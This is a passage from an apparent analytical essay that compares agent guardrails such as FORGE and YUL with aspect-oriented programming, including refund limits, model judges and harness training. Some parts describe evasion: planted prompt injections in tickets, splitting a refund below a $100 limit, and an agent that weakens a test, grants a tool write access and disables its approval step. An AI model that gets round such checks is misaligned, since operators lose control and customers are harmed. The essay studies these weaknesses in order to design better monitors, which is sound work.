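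By this definition, the shop's refund aspect is not harmless, because it returns a message that the refund is on hold, and the model may then inform the customer, offer store credit or request three payments of $80. A harmless version would have to end the run, leaving the customer without an answer. Yu classifies checks on authorisation, tool scope and prompt injection as "before" advice, which in AspectJ can prevent a call only by throwing an exception. Such a check would be harmless if the exception ended the run, but not if the harness turned it into a message for the model.

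Developers often want a guardrail to influence the model. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes a guardrail meant to stop coding agents from adding outdated package versions to a project. It intercepts the change, looks up the latest release and, if the agent's version is outdated, blocks the change and tells the model which version to use. The researchers gave 60 programming tasks to Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and to OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running each task three times with YUL and three times without.

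| Agent | Runs with an outdated version, without YUL | Runs with an outdated first attempt, with YUL | Of those, ended on the latest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42 of 146 | 42 of 144 | 39 |
| OpenCode | 54 of 139 | 54 of 148 | 52 |

The agents made the mistake about as often with YUL as without it, so the benefit came from the second attempt. Advice harmless in Dantas and Walker's sense could have stopped the outdated versions but not supplied the right ones.

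A good reply to this objection is that around advice in AspectJ could always return its own value, and an ordinary program can test for an error and try something else. FORGE sends a denial to the agent through the same channel as a tool failure, which an agent has to handle anyway. This is therefore the old problem of advice that isn't harmless. It is worse in agents because a programmer can read in the source code how an ordinary program reacts to an error, but can't list a model's possible reactions in advance.

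The guarantee for individual actions still holds, because every retry is a new join point and goes through the check again. But the developer can no longer predict a guarded agent's behaviour from tests of the unguarded one. The developer also has to design the wording of the refusal. A message that mentions the $100 limit helps the model explain the delay to an honest customer, but it also gives the model the figure it needs to split the refund into amounts below it.

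### Rules about history, origin and meaning

The pointcuts in the AspectJ examples match names and argument types. Many of the shop's rules concern other things, such as what happened earlier in the run, where a request came from, or what a sentence means.

Taking history into account doesn't stretch the idea of an aspect, and researchers had answered this part of the objection by the mid-2000s. AspectJ can restrict a selection to join points that occur while another method is executing. In an example from Dantas and Walker, advice checks the call stack, the list of calls in progress, so that two helper functions for opening files run only if one particular function called them directly. Their limit on new files keeps a count between calls, and Hamlen and Jones's security automata can record that a program has read a file. Palumbo and colleagues define a pointcut as covering the run so far.

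Rules about where data came from are harder to enforce with aspects. Suppose the agent reads a ticket with a planted comment and then requests a refund. The call that read the ticket has already left the call stack, so only the text in the model's input connects the two calls. In 2003 Hidehiko Masuhara and Kazunori Kawauchi proposed pointcuts that follow data instead of calls, for instance to find web pages that contain unchecked user input. In an ordinary program, such a pointcut can trace a single value from one variable to the next. An aspect can express a rule about origin for an agent too, but a model's output may depend on its whole input, so the rule will also block harmless actions, such as the thank-you note to the vendor.

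Rules about meaning can look just like rules about records. In Palumbo and colleagues' customer-service policies, the retail rules track which payment method the customer originally used for each order, a fact the software can look up. One airline rule refuses certain cancellations:

```
Deny(a) :- Actions(a),
           is_tool(a, "cancel_reservation"),
           UserErrorCancellationReason().
```

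The last condition is true if the customer wants to cancel because of their own mistake. The Datalog engine treats this condition like any other, but a function outside the engine has to work out the reason from what the customer wrote. Customers can reword their reasons, and in some of the test conversations they did.

So the objection fails for history. For origin, it means that the rules are less precise. For meaning, the pointcut can be no more accurate than the function it calls.

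### Advice that depends on a model

That function may itself be a language model, in which case it will make errors at some rate, as all guard models do, and an attacker can influence it through the text it reads. Programmers also make mistakes in ordinary advice, and ordinary advice also processes text from attackers, but a programmer can find a mistake in fixed code, correct it and confirm with a test that it stays corrected. After retraining a model judge or changing its prompt, she can only estimate how often it will still be wrong.

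The FORGE theorem applies to such a judge only in a weak sense. Palumbo and colleagues allow a fact in the policy to mean whatever a classifier returned. Suppose the shop has a rule against replies that promise an unapproved refund, and a judge fails to recognise such a promise. There are two ways to define the fact that the rule uses:

- If the fact means "the judge found a promise", the record is accurate, because the judge found none. The theorem holds, and the verdict to allow the reply counts as correct.
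- If the fact means "the reply contains a promise", the record is wrong. The theorem's assumption fails, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

The customer reads the promise in both cases. The first definition keeps the proof intact by proving less.

sasylabs' own argument against prompts applies here too. When the policy and the customer's message share one context, the message takes part in the decision about whether the policy applies to it. A judge that reads the customer's message has the same weakness. The blog post asks for a deterministic monitor that doesn't rely on the model's judgement, yet FORGE's rules can call a language model. This is still better than relying on the agent to police itself, because the judge can have a narrower task and no tools, and an attacker usually has to fool both models with the same text.

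Harmless advice also gives protection in the wrong direction for a guardrail. Dantas and Walker's types stop the advice from influencing the main program but let data flow freely from the program to the advice. A guardrail corresponds to the advice, and it needs protection from the agent and its inputs, which the shop distrusts. A numerical check mostly has this protection already, because an attacker can only make the amount larger or smaller. No comparable type system can separate the text that a model judge should evaluate from the text that might redirect it.

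Aspects remain a good model of where and when the check runs, but the comparison is limited because the developer has only measured error rates to judge whether the check itself (the advice) is correct. FORGE also has to turn the judge's uncertain answer into true or false before the rules can use it. Palumbo and colleagues suggest that a future policy language could carry the uncertainty through to the decision.

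### The policy in the prompt and the training

Removing an aspect from an ordinary program should leave a program without that concern. Dantas and Walker rely on this in their proof, which compares each program with a version in which every aspect does nothing. But removing the refund aspect from an agent leaves the $100 limit in its prompt, and its training may also have made it careful with money. The rule is therefore scattered again, across the code, the prompt, and perhaps the model's weights.

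Training can also make the underlying model likely to do what the guardrail forbids. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for software projects, has no command that fills in the latest version of a component, so the agents in the YUL experiment relied on version numbers their models had learned in training. Without YUL, both agents used an outdated version in all 30 runs that involved the service. They typically chose version 4 of one common component when the latest was 7.0.1.

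Ordinary software has duplicate rules too. A shop's website might disable the refund button for amounts over $100 while its server enforces the limit. Disabling the button saves staff a pointless click, but only the server's check provides security. An agent's prompt can serve the same purpose as the disabled button, which fits Gertler and colleagues' distinction between guidance for the model and enforced permission rules.

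An early test of FORGE suggests that an agent can manage without the written policy in its prompt. Palumbo and colleagues ran three models on six customer-service tasks, five times each. With the policy in the prompt and no monitor, the agents passed 52 of 90 trials. With FORGE and no policy in the prompt, they passed 88. The researchers had picked the tasks to represent different kinds of violation, which probably enlarged the gap. FORGE's advantage was much smaller in the larger test described earlier, which kept the policy in the prompt throughout. Neither test included agents with no monitor and no policy in the prompt, so the results don't show how much of the policy the models would have followed anyway.

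An agent without the policy in its prompt learns about a rule only when a call fails. In the six-task test, the average trial took about 28% longer and cost about 25% more without the policy in the prompt. An agent that hasn't been told the limit may also promise the customer $240 before it requests the refund.

Because of this difference, the blog post is wrong to claim that a revised policy applies to the entire system without further changes. The revision applies to every action the monitor checks, but it doesn't update the copy of the policy in the prompt. This doesn't weaken enforcement, but it means that no single module contains everything about the concern.

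### Models trained for a harness

Aspect-oriented programming treats the main program and the aspects as separate, and a weaver combines them. The separation is less clear in agents. Gertler and colleagues note that developers post-train models with particular harnesses, meaning that the later stages of training use a specific product's tools and message formats. They conclude that the boundary between model and harness isn't always sharp, and that a description of a harness should include the model it runs with.

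Changing the harness can considerably alter both task performance and safety results. In one comparison that Gertler and colleagues cite, GPT-4o solved 21.5% of a set of hard tasks with a harness built for them and 6.7% with a general-purpose one. OpenAI reported that its models' tendency to attack systems outside their assignment could fall more than a hundredfold when it replaced a research harness with its production harness and system prompt. That figure comes from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments. Because the harness and the prompt changed together, it also doesn't isolate the effect of either. Neither result shows that training with a particular harness caused the difference.

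Such training probably affects how a model responds when a guardrail refuses a call. A model trained on thousands of blocked calls in one format may recover well from refusals in that format and badly from refusals in another. The YUL results are mildly reassuring, since the same kind of message worked with two models in two harnesses. But the message named the exact fix, which makes recovery easy, and both harnesses are well-known products.

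Programmers also write ordinary code for a particular platform, and code developed with an aspect in place can come to depend on it. If an aspect always retries failed payments, for example, nobody may notice that the payment code can't handle a failure. The dependence between model and harness is a version of this problem, but harder to examine because it is in the model's weights. It doesn't weaken the guarantee for individual actions, because FORGE makes no assumptions about the model and holds the same calls whichever model produces them. But it limits how far test results carry over, so a shop that switches models has to measure task completion and recovery from refusals again, even if its rules haven't changed.

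The comparison breaks down more seriously when the agent can edit its own harness. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that first changes a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then gives a new tool permission to write files, and finally disables the approval for that tool. No single step necessarily shows a loss of control, but together the steps remove the checks. With aspects, the main program doesn't usually rewrite the advice that constrains it, and a proof that every action passes the check gives little assurance about an action that removes the check. The comparison therefore holds only while the agent can't change the policy or the code that intercepts actions, which is Anderson's requirement that the monitor be tamperproof.
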